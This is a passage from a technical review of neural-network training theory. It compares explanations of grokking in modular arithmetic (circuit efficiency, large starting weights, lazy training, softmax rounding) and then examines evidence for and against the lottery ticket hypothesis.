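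Varma and colleagues used one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. They first measured the parameter norm each circuit needed to produce a given logit. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which have no rule to learn. To isolate the general circuit, they trained others on so much data that the rotation algorithm accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the general ones did not. Results varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some general ones.

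To test ungrokking, they trained networks on the whole table and then on subsets of different sizes. Test accuracy stayed high with large subsets but fell to nearly zero with small ones, although the networks still answered every training example correctly. The change was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They repeated the test on nine other tasks, including operations on permutations. Many of these networks also lost their test accuracy, and for most tasks the strength of weight decay again made little difference.

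Semi-grokking was harder to find because networks take extremely long to generalize on so little data. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12 to 16% of the table. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks were also grokking slowly and would have generalized fully with more training.

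Ungrokking is much better evidence. Researchers already knew about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns from new data, so a fall in accuracy alone would not have been very surprising. But these networks continued training on only part of their original data. Varma and colleagues also predicted that there would be a sharp threshold and that the strength of weight decay would have no effect, and either prediction could have failed. Nobody had reported such behaviour, so they had not adjusted the theory to fit it. In Lakatos's terms, the theory predicted new facts as well as explaining a known one.

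The result about weight decay also distinguishes between two accounts of why networks adding modulo 53 did not generalize with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. Nanda and colleagues, who reported that finding, speculated that a small table is easy to memorize, so stronger weight decay is needed to favour the general circuit. On Varma and colleagues' account, stronger weight decay should only make the switch faster, and the networks with weaker weight decay may have needed more time. The ungrokking curves support this account, though nobody has reported running the modulo 53 networks for long enough to check.

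The critical size is less definite than the theory implies. Networks that started out generalizing settled at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a new network reached the same accuracy with about 2,000. If only efficiency mattered, the starting point should make no difference. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

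### Which algorithm networks learn

In the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that rotation is not the only way that transformers learn to add. They call it the Clock algorithm and describe another, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. In the modulo 7 example, the average of the points for 5 and 4 lies in the direction 231.4°, and doubling this angle gives the position of the answer. The numbers 6 and 3 also add up to 9, and their average lies in the same direction but much closer to the centre, at a distance of 0.22 instead of 0.90. The Pizza logit is

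|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

so it is about four times smaller for 6 + 3 than for 5 + 4. The Clock logit is the same for both.

This difference let them identify a network's algorithm from its outputs. They trained a transformer whose attention always gave both inputs equal weight, then kept one circle of its embeddings at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. A standard transformer followed the Clock pattern. They think this is because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. When they gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock.

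By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks had altered attention, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The two algorithms may be versions of the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each neuron in an adding network responds to a group of nearby answers on one circle, and the groups from several circles overlap at the right answer.

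They derived how many circles this requires. With n as the modulus, m randomly chosen frequencies give a probability of at least ρ that the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of 113, an even chance of success and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough, which is within the range Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus ten times larger needs only six. In networks trained on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The unification therefore made a quantitative prediction that the separate descriptions had not. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports the unification by showing that the Pizza's averages are a flattened version of a shape that other adding networks use, and that all of them convert this shape into logits in the same way.

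Varma and colleagues' account doesn't depend on which general algorithm a network learns, as long as the algorithm is efficient. But the dispute over the algorithm affects how they measure the circuits. Because nobody knows how the memorizing circuit works, they count everything in the logits that the Clock formula leaves out as memorization. In a Pizza network, this method would wrongly count part of the general circuit as memorization.

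Results on other operations have also depended on the method of analysis. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they look simple if the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 6 equal to 3³ and 4 equal to 3⁴. To multiply 6 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 3. The network likewise turns multiplication into addition and then adds by rotation.

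It is less clear which algorithm networks learn for permutations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation algorithm to them, but according to McCracken and colleagues, another group examined networks trained in the same way and found a different algorithm.

Changing the training procedure can also change how concentrated the circuit is. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeated the frequency ablations on networks that add modulo 31, where there are 15 possible frequencies. Networks trained in the usual way needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3. In every network, under both rules, keeping the strongest frequencies worked better than keeping random ones.

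There is some evidence that similar circuits exist in a much larger model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, uses a single mechanism for several kinds of addition, including sums of months and of hours. The mechanism is made up of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. This widens the scope of the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the model grokked addition or that it learned these circles because they are efficient.

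### Later tests of the efficiency account

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) seemed to produce grokking below the critical size. They used distillation, in which one network learns from another's output probabilities. The teacher had grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and the student learned it modulo 107. With 20% of the table, networks trained without a teacher did not generalize in 30,000 steps. Those with a teacher generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while their weight norm was rising.

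Singh and colleagues put the critical size at 25% of the table, because networks given that much data or less did not generalize without a teacher. But those networks trained for a limited time. Varma and colleagues defined the critical size by where training eventually settles, and some of their networks trained on about 12% of the table generalized fully after millions of epochs. The teacher's probabilities also contain information that the answers alone lack. So the result doesn't refute the critical dataset size, but it does show that a network can reach a general solution without a falling norm, at least when another network guides it.

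*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured the delay across 384 combinations of settings. According to its fitted formula, doubling the training data cuts the time to grokking by a factor of about 4, while doubling weight decay cuts it by a factor of about 1.6. The paper also reports that below a weight decay of about 1, networks fail to generalize however long they train. This would contradict Varma and colleagues' view that any weight decay should eventually be enough, but a finite experiment can't distinguish a network that will never generalize from one that is very slow to do so.

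*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* illustrates the problem. The experimenters rescaled the weights after every training step to hold the total norm constant, and the networks still grokked at every norm they tried within a moderate range. Raising the norm by 10% of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled the delay, so a network with a high norm could seem never to generalize if training stopped too early. This fits the efficiency account reasonably well, since a network with a fixed norm can still lower its training loss by shifting weight to the circuit that produces larger logits from the same amount of weight. But the experimenters did not manipulate the circuits, so they could not show that this happened.

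### What remains unexplained

Varma and colleagues consider reliance on weight decay their account's biggest limitation, because Power and colleagues had seen grokking without it. They suspect, but did not test, that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize without some form of regularization. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes could not. To complete the account, researchers would have to find out which kinds of regularization favour the general circuit.

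The account also assumes only two groups of circuits, one fast and wasteful and the other slow and efficient. This is plausible for modular addition, but a language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar and other skills. Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in speed and efficiency, so a single sudden switch is less likely.

The largest gap is that nobody knows why the general circuit is slow to form. In the simulation, the researchers made it slow by giving it a small starting value. Efficiency can explain why a network eventually ends up using the general circuit, but the long delay that makes grokking surprising depends on this unexplained slowness. The account also doesn't explain why the delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks. For tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, Varma and colleagues accept Liu and colleagues' explanation that unusually large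 starting weights cause the delay. They expect a different cause in modular arithmetic, where grokking occurs even with ordinary starting weights.

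## Comparing rival causes of grokking

Other researchers blame the training setup for how long the general solution takes to appear. They have pointed to large starting weights, outputs scaled up so much that the network can fit its data without learning new features, and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

### Large starting weights

Liu and colleagues found that test loss is lowest near a particular weight norm, w_c, while training loss stays close to zero at every norm above it. Once a network that starts above w_c has fitted its training data, the training loss has little effect on the weights, and only weight decay or other regularization moves the network toward w_c.

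Under weight decay of strength γ, the norm shrinks exponentially. Getting from a starting norm w₀ down to w_c takes

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ,

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and the network starts at twice w_c. It needs about 690 steps if γ is 1, and about 6,900 if γ is 0.1.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network of the same design. When its starting weights were twice the usual size, the network never generalized without weight decay, and with weight decay γ, the time it took to generalize was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula implies. When its starting weights were half the usual size, it generalized quickly whatever the weight decay. The inverse relation also held over roughly a hundredfold range of γ in a transformer that learned modular addition. On handwritten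 digits it held only for γ between about 0.1 and 1, and networks with less weight decay generalized sooner than predicted.

Outside arithmetic, Liu and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size. It fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000 steps. In a network that predicted a property of molecules, tripling the starting weights delayed the fall in test loss to around step 10,000. When Liu and colleagues held a transformer's weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, grokking on modular addition almost disappeared.

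Networks can grok modular arithmetic even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a network needs larger weights to fit the data before it has arranged the numbers usefully, so the weight norm it starts with is too large once it has found a good arrangement.

The molecule experiment used no weight decay, so the account relies there on an inferred implicit regularization. This weakens the account on the content test, because a hidden regularizer could explain almost any late generalization. But the account does rule out a network that starts with a weight norm above w_c and generalizes while that norm rises.

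The fixed-norm experiments in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* support a role for the norm, but a different one from its role in the formula. Networks left to train freely grokked at nearly the same norm each time. Networks held at 85% of that norm took about 1,500 steps to grok, compared with 4,100 at 100%, 13,400 at 115% and 27,900 at 130%. Rescaling the weights once and then training without a fixed norm changed the time by no more than about 15%, because training soon restored the usual norm.

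The effect of weight norm on grokking nearly vanished in transformers with layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal activity and so cancels the size of the weights before it. In these transformers, holding the norm of one group of weights high delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. This suggests that the norm matters mainly because it sets the scale of the network's outputs.

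### A late start to feature learning

Kumar and colleagues found a case of grokking that the weight-norm account rules out. They trained a two-layer network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. Test loss fell long after training loss did, and the weight norm rose throughout. Chou and colleagues cite a similar result by Golechha on handwritten digits.

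Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to lazy training. While a network's weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, its output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how much the output changes with each weight. This is linear regression with the entries of ∇f(w₀, x) as its features, and the features are fixed before training. If they suit the task badly, the network can fit its training examples but will do poorly on new ones. It generalizes later, when the weights have moved far enough for the features themselves to change.

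The researchers controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. If α is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the features barely change. They also divided the learning rate by α², which kept the early speed of training the same.

The test case was a network trained to learn the square of one linear combination of its D inputs. The starting features mostly capture linear functions, so a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn the square, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. Grokking should appear when the training set is between these two sizes, and it did. Test loss rose at first, because the network tried to fit a linear function, and fell once its weights turned toward the right combination. Larger values of α, which make training lazier, lengthened the delay,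 and small ones removed it. Networks whose starting features were less suited to the task took longer to generalize but ended with a lower test loss, because they had to learn better features.

Another experiment ranked possible sets of labels by how well the untrained network's features could fit them. The network learned the top-ranked labels right away, grokked the 70th set and never generalized on the 100th. The account predicted this order from a measurement made before training, though it did not predict that grokking would occur at the 70th set.

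This account also explains much of the evidence for the weight-norm account, since large starting weights are one way to make a network lazy. Reducing α eliminated grokking on Liu and colleagues' handwritten digits without any change to the starting weights, and nearly eliminated it in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* combines these methods into one ratio, the size of the weights relative to the size of the target. Shrinking the starting weights, shrinking the output, or enlarging the targets lowers this ratio and shortens the delay.

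Weight decay plays a smaller role in this account. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, it triggers or speeds up the transition from lazy to rich training, which otherwise tends to come later and less sharply. In January 2026, *To Grok Grokking* noted that many experiments support the lazy-to-rich account, but that nobody had rigorously proved that the transition produces grokking from start to finish.

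### Rounding errors and growing logits

Kumar and colleagues' counterexample used squared error and a shallow network. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. With this loss, grokking often fails without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the failure to the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

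Computers usually store a number in 32 bits, enough for about seven significant digits. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 9 and two wrong answers each have −9. Softmax divides the right answer's exponential by the sum of all three exponentials. That sum is about 1.00000003 times the right answer's exponential, and the computer rounds this factor to 1. The right answer's probability becomes exactly 1 and its loss exactly 0, so training no longer pushes its logit up. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. It starts when the right logit exceeds the others by about 16.

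The logits get that large because a network that gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by scaling them up, as Varma and colleagues had noted. This scaling, which Prieto and colleagues call naïve loss minimization, changes none of the network's answers. After the networks had fitted their data, the updates to the output layer pointed almost entirely toward larger logits. On this account, growing logits delay generalization, and if nothing restrains them, rounding eventually stops the network from learning at all.

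Prieto and colleagues tested the role of rounding by training networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, at several levels of precision. On the larger training sets, test accuracy rose until most examples had collapsed and then stopped rising, earliest in 16 bits and latest in 64. With only 40% of the addition table to train on, the networks did not generalize even in 64 bits. In another run, they removed the right answer's gradient partway through training, and a network that had been generalizing stopped improving.

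They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and

s(x) = 1 / (1 − x) if x is below 0.

With this function, called StableMax, the logits 9, −9 and −9 become 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The right answer then has a probability of 0.98, so the network can still learn. With StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm increased substantially.

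A second change targeted the growth of the logits. If g is the gradient and w the weights, the researchers updated the weights using only

g − [(w · g) / (w · w)] w,

which removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. Networks trained this way generalized almost as soon as they fitted their data. One reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

Each change affects more than its target. With plain gradient descent, steps at right angles to the weights hardly change the weight norm, so using the modified gradient is similar to fixing the norm, which Liu and colleagues had already done to remove grokking. StableMax prevents rounding, but it also changes the loss function. In the example, the loss is about 0.02 instead of 0.00000003, so gradients would be far larger even on a computer that never rounded. StableMax also reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection,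 from 69.3% to 65.9%, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a replacement for softmax.

### Correcting the rounding alone

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed the error without changing the loss. If m is the right answer's lead over the others combined, the gradient on its logit is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The two sides are mathematically equal, but standard software uses the left side, which rounds to zero once m exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic. The right side stays accurate until m is about 88.

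Without weight decay, the correction made a large difference. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, a network with the standard formula reached 61% test accuracy and then fell to 23% when it hit the limit, while one with the corrected formula continued to 85%. With weight decay, the difference was small. On addition modulo 31, average test accuracy was 94% with the standard formula, 97% with StableMax and 100% with the corrected formula.

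Barron and colleagues also explain why grokking experiments reach this limit so often. Most of them use the Adam optimizer, which divides each gradient by a running average of its size plus a small constant, ε. Weight decay and Adam's updates balance when m is about ln(1/ε). With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, they balance at 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit, whereas with 10⁻⁷ they balance at 16.1, just below the limit, and training runs smoothly.

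Rounding can stop a network from generalizing, but it does not cause the delay in ordinary grokking. Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues computed the loss in 64 bits, and their networks still grokked. Prieto and colleagues' explanation of the delay depends on the growth of the logits, for which the evidence is less direct.

Rounding errors sometimes help a network generalize. During long training without weight decay, the loss can suddenly spike, a pattern called the slingshot mechanism. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed that computing the loss in 64 bits eliminates these spikes. Once the gradients for the correct answers round to zero, the running averages kept by the Adam optimizer shrink. When a few of these gradients become nonzero again, Adam divides them by tiny numbers and makes an update around 50 times larger than the one before. On modular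 division, test accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Liu, Cao and colleagues suggest that the spikes move the network away from poor solutions.

Barron and colleagues found that the benefit of a spike depends on the setup. In networks with layer normalization and no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights, so later steps change them relatively less, as if the learning rate had been lowered. In the networks trained on a² + b², which had neither layer normalization nor weight decay, the spike destroyed most of the progress.

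### Experiments that separate the accounts

In 2023, Quintin Pope trained networks on modular arithmetic with the loss calculated at higher, 64-bit precision, using full-batch gradient descent, a low learning rate and no weight decay. They did not generalize. A commenter replied that the runs had lasted only 30,000 steps and that such a network might need one to ten million. Pope answered that networks did generalize within 30,000 steps when he used batches of 50 examples or raised the learning rate to 0.07, though the higher rate was less stable.

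His comparison shows that small batches and large steps can replace weight decay, but it doesn't resolve the objection about length, because ten million steps might also have been too few. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and others that plain gradient descent with cross-entropy and no weight decay would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Gradients shrink as the network becomes confident, so the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Adam can be much faster because it enlarges small gradients.

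Prieto and colleagues found that higher precision helped, which seems to conflict with Pope's result, but they too saw no generalization in 64 bits on their smallest training set. Higher precision also removes the spikes, which Pope regarded as accidental regularization. Higher precision can therefore help or hurt, depending on how close the network is to generalizing without the spikes.

The table compares what the three accounts predict.

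| Change | Large weights (Liu and colleagues) | Lazy to rich (Kumar and colleagues) | Growing logits and rounding (Prieto and colleagues) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove weight decay, squared error | No generalization unless something else shrinks the weights | Late generalization is possible | Possible, because larger outputs can overshoot the target | Shallow networks grokked with a rising norm; deeper ones did not generalize |
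| Remove weight decay, cross-entropy | As above | Late generalization is possible | Learning stops when the logits grow too large | No generalization on 40% of the addition table; StableMax restored it |
| Shrink outputs, keep weight decay | No change if the norm itself is the cause | Shorter delay | Shorter delay is possible | Delay nearly vanished in a transformer |
| Shrink outputs, no weight decay, cross-entropy | No change | Shorter delay | No generalization while rounding persists | No output scale produced generalization |
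| Compute the loss in 64 bits, no weight decay | No change | No change | Learning continues for longer | Higher test accuracy on larger training sets; none on 40% of the table, or in Pope's 30,000 steps |

Liu and colleagues could accommodate the third row by letting w_c depend on the output scale, but then the norm would no longer be the basic cause. The fourth row is a problem for Kumar and colleagues, whose theory assumes exact arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues think rounding kept those networks from leaving the lazy regime.

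An experiment could check this by rescaling the outputs while using the corrected formula of Barron and colleagues. All the networks would start from the same weights and train on the same 40% of the addition table, with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. If they generalized only at small output scales, laziness would be the main obstacle. If they generalized after similar delays at every scale, rounding would have been the obstacle in the earlier runs. If none generalized, something else must be missing, such as a restraint on the logits.

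The experimenter should also record the weight norm, the change in the network's features and the share of examples whose gradient rounds to zero. Without these measurements, it would be hard to rule out that a success came about in a way none of the accounts describes. The experiment would also need long runs, as the networks held at a high norm did.

### One curve with several causes

The three accounts conflict less than they appear to. Large starting weights put a network in the lazy training regime, growing logits can keep it from learning better features, and rounding errors can then stop its training. Weight decay counteracts all three. The main conflict is over whether the weight norm has to fall for grokking to occur, and the experiments with squared error and StableMax show that it does not.

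Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, consider the causal role of the norm unclear. They propose that the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights, is what matters. This could explain several of the cases above, because large weights and fading gradients both make this ratio small. But the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because in the fixed-norm experiments, making the norm about 50% larger lengthened the delay 19-fold, while multiplying the learning rate by eight shortened it only about two- or threefold.

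A mathematical model shows how separate causes can produce the same grokking curve. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, October 2026) analyzes a simple learner given one weak feature that always indicates the right label, along with hundreds of random features unrelated to it. The learner fits most of its training labels with the random features and learns the useful one slowly because its signal is weak. Test accuracy therefore rises late, even without weight decay.

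Too much weight decay prevents grokking in this model. The weight on the useful feature, scaled so that 1 is ideal, settles at about

1 − λ / (εq),

or at zero if this is negative. Here λ is the strength of weight decay, ε is now the strength of the useful signal, and q is the share of the variation in the labels that the random features can't fit. With 400 examples and 360 random features, q is about 0.1. If ε is 0.01, the useful feature's weight settles at 0.9 when λ is 0.0001, which is enough for 95% test accuracy. When λ is 0.001 it settles at zero, and the learner never generalizes.

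With 395 random features instead of 360, a different delay appears. The weight on the useful feature can approach 1 while the random features still disturb predictions on new data, and this effect fades very slowly. Someone looking only at the accuracy curves could not tell whether the learner was slow to find the useful feature or to discard the useless ones. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may be another case of fast and slow processes in the same training run, but their model does not show that the causes are the same.

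The evidence from real networks is similarly mixed. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, who found that support for each type of explanation varies with the task, architecture and training settings. Chou and colleagues also measured a difference between grokking on arithmetic and grokking on handwritten digits.

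"Grokking" is best treated as the name of a type of learning curve, which different training setups can produce for different reasons. Anyone who claims that grokking is really something else has to specify the loss function, starting weights, regularization and numerical precision. For instance, even if double descent and grokking were proven to share a cause in networks with enlarged starting weights, they might not share one in a transformer that learns modular addition from starting weights of ordinary size.

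## Checking an analogy, with lottery tickets as the case

Someone who buys many lottery tickets is more likely to win than someone who buys one. According to the lottery ticket conjecture, large networks are easier to train for a similar reason, because they contain more subnetworks that might have good starting weights. The evidence that such subnetworks exist is much stronger than the evidence that they explain why large networks train well.

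### How the hypothesis came to support the conjecture

Frankle and Carbin usually looked for tickets by removing about 20% of the remaining weights in each round, which leaves about 21% after seven rounds and about 3.5% after 15. Every round includes a full training run, so finding a small ticket takes far more computation than training the large network once.

Every ticket found this way also comes from a large network that had already trained well, so the experiments can't show whether that network would have failed without the ticket. Frankle and Carbin left open whether a winning ticket is necessary or sufficient for training to succeed.

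Later writers were often less careful. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) collects 40 quotations that suggest or reinforce the conjecture, including four from Frankle and Carbin's own paper. Some writers called the conjecture the lottery ticket hypothesis, and others treated it as established. In 2024, for example, Li and colleagues described the idea that larger models are more likely to contain a winning ticket as "supported by subsequent empirical and theoretical work".

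A 2020 paper with "Proving the lottery ticket hypothesis" in its title added to the confusion. In it, Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training. Researchers call this the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. It doesn't concern training, so it can't explain why training works better in large networks.

The quotations don't show how common the mistake is, because Martinelli and colleagues searched for sentences that made it. Their list also includes a remark by Jeffares and van der Schaar that endorses only the hypothesis itself. But the mistake persists. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes training as a search of the large network for good subnetworks, and presents this as part of the hypothesis. A comment in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*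 similarly describes SGD as exploring many candidate solutions in parallel.

### Tickets that appear only after some training

In larger networks, the lottery ticket hypothesis itself lacks support in its original form. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and reset the surviving weights to their starting values. After retraining, this subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. The same connections with new random weights reached 73.4%, and a randomly pruned network reached 73.1%, so the supposed ticket had almost no advantage over either.

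The remedy was rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of from the start. The ResNet-50 subnetwork matched the full network when rewound to epoch 5, about 5.5% of the way through training.

To find out why the timing matters, the researchers copied a network at some step k and trained the two copies with the data in different random orders. They then measured the error of networks with weights

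αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two trained copies and α goes from 0 to 1. If the error stays level along this line, the two networks are linearly mode connected. If it rises, the barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends. Frankle and colleagues treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

When the copies separated at the very start of training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. This barrier disappeared when they separated later, after 3% of training in a small ResNet and 20% in ResNet-50. Giving the later copies a full-length training run made no difference in the two networks where the researchers checked, so the barrier had not disappeared just because the copies had less time to drift apart.

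Heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when two copies of the subnetwork had no barrier between them. Small networks met this condition from the start, and larger ones met it only after rewinding. The pattern also held when a lower or more gradually increasing learning rate made a ticket succeed. The pattern is a correlation, but it accounts for conflicting results that earlier studies left unexplained.

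The conjecture attributes success to lucky starting weights, so it has difficulty explaining ResNet-50, where the useful weights appeared only after several epochs of training the full network. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling rewound subnetworks winning tickets. The starting weights may still contain a ticket that their pruning method cannot find.

The barrier measure has proved useful outside pruning. *Model Merging* (2026), on combining trained networks into one, still uses it.

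### Tickets return to the pruned solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, investigated why tickets are easier to train than other sparse networks. They first measured the size of the gradient, which determines how much a small training step lowers the loss. At the start of training, the tickets' gradients were about as weak as those of other sparse networks.

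However, a trained ticket was close to the pruned network it came from. In ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed, the distance between their weights was about 39, compared with 216 when the same connections started from new random weights. There was no barrier between the ticket and the pruned network. Five trained tickets disagreed on 8.9% of test images, while five networks trained from random weights disagreed on 20.4%. Combining the five tickets' predictions raised accuracy by only 0.54 points, compared with 2.89 for the other five networks, because the tickets had learned nearly the same thing.

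The choice of connections, together with the early weights, leads training back to a solution that the large network has already found. This helps explain why a ticket is ruined by new random weights, which start it elsewhere in the space of possible weights. The ticket still needs training, though. Frankle and Carbin found that its weights move further during training than the network's other weights.

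It also helps explain why nobody has found a practical way to identify tickets in advance. Several methods prune a network before training, but later work cited by Evci and colleagues suggests that these methods help because of how many connections they keep in each layer rather than which ones. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that the original procedure is sensitive to training settings and that sparse networks may run little faster on current hardware. They credit lottery ticket research with influencing other ways of making networks more efficient, such as storing weights at lower precision and finetuning only a few of them. By 2023, Jonathan Frankle did not think that "people should be working on lottery tickets as a research area", though he thought his paper held lessons about how to do science.

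None of this refutes the conjecture. The large network may have found its solution because it contained the ticket. Testing this requires keeping the ticket and changing the rest of the network.

### A winning ticket in a larger network

Martinelli and colleagues made this change, starting from three properties of real lotteries: one winning ticket is enough to win (sufficiency), the chance of winning rises predictably with the number of tickets (scaling), and tickets do not affect one another (independence).

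For the first test, the researchers created data with a "teacher" network that had four hidden neurons and trained "student" networks to reproduce its outputs. Four neurons are enough to do this perfectly, but only 7 of 100 four-neuron students succeeded. They treated the starting weights of these seven as winning tickets, then added a fifth neuron to each ticket and tried 30 sets of random starting weights for it. If a winning ticket were sufficient, all 210 runs would have succeeded, but only about 65% did.

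One extra neuron can interfere with the ticket's training. Suppose the right output is 1 and the ticket produces 0.4. Training the ticket alone would raise its output. But if the extra neuron adds 0.9, the total is 1.3, so training pushes the ticket's output down. For the whole network to succeed, the extra neuron has to learn something useful or stop having any effect.

The second test used a network with six convolutional layers, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Martinelli and colleagues restored half of the connections that pruning had removed from a ticket. They chose the restored connections' starting weights so that the ticket's first gradient pointed as nearly as possible opposite to its first gradient when trained alone. Training then continued normally. Accuracy fell at almost every level of pruning. The exceptions were the smallest tickets, where the added capacity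 seems to have outweighed the interference.

The result with adversarial weights shows that the rest of a network can make a ticket fail, but the conjecture is about networks with ordinary random weights. When Martinelli and colleagues gave the restored connections random weights, the tickets did as well as before or slightly better. They reply that one counterexample refutes a general rule. That is fair, but the only evidence against sufficiency with random weights comes from the very small teacher-student networks. The adversarial weights could also grow larger than the random ones, and large weights might harm training for other reasons.

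### How quickly failures should disappear

If any winning subnetwork is enough, and subnetworks succeed or fail independently, a large network can fail only if all its subnetworks would fail. Let p be the probability that a four-neuron network fails. A network with m hidden neurons contains

N = m! / (4! × (m − 4)!)

different sets of four neurons, so it should fail with a probability of at most p to the power N. To illustrate, suppose that p is 0.9. A network with eight neurons contains 70 sets of four, and 0.9⁷⁰ is about 0.0006. Doubling the width would nearly eliminate failure.

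Martinelli and colleagues compared this prediction with 4,000 training runs at each width from four to seven neurons. Wider networks failed less often, but the failure rate fell far more slowly than predicted. The prediction is even further off if every subset of connections counts as a ticket, as many descriptions of the lottery imply. A five-neuron network with two inputs and one output then contains 455 tickets, and with p at 0.9 it would fail about once in 10²¹ runs.

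The count is too high because many of the tickets are nearly the same, and two subnetworks that share three of their four neurons are not separate chances to win. Martinelli and colleagues give two other ways of counting that reduce this problem. One counts only subnetworks with no neurons in common, so eight neurons make two tickets. The other treats each neuron as a ticket and requires at least four to succeed. The table applies all three counting methods to the example, where each neuron would succeed with a probability of about 0.56. Like Martinelli and colleagues' graph, the table allows fractional numbers of separate subnetworks.

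| Hidden neurons | Sets of four | Failure if all sets are independent | Failure if single neurons are independent | Failure if only separate sets count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.0006 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

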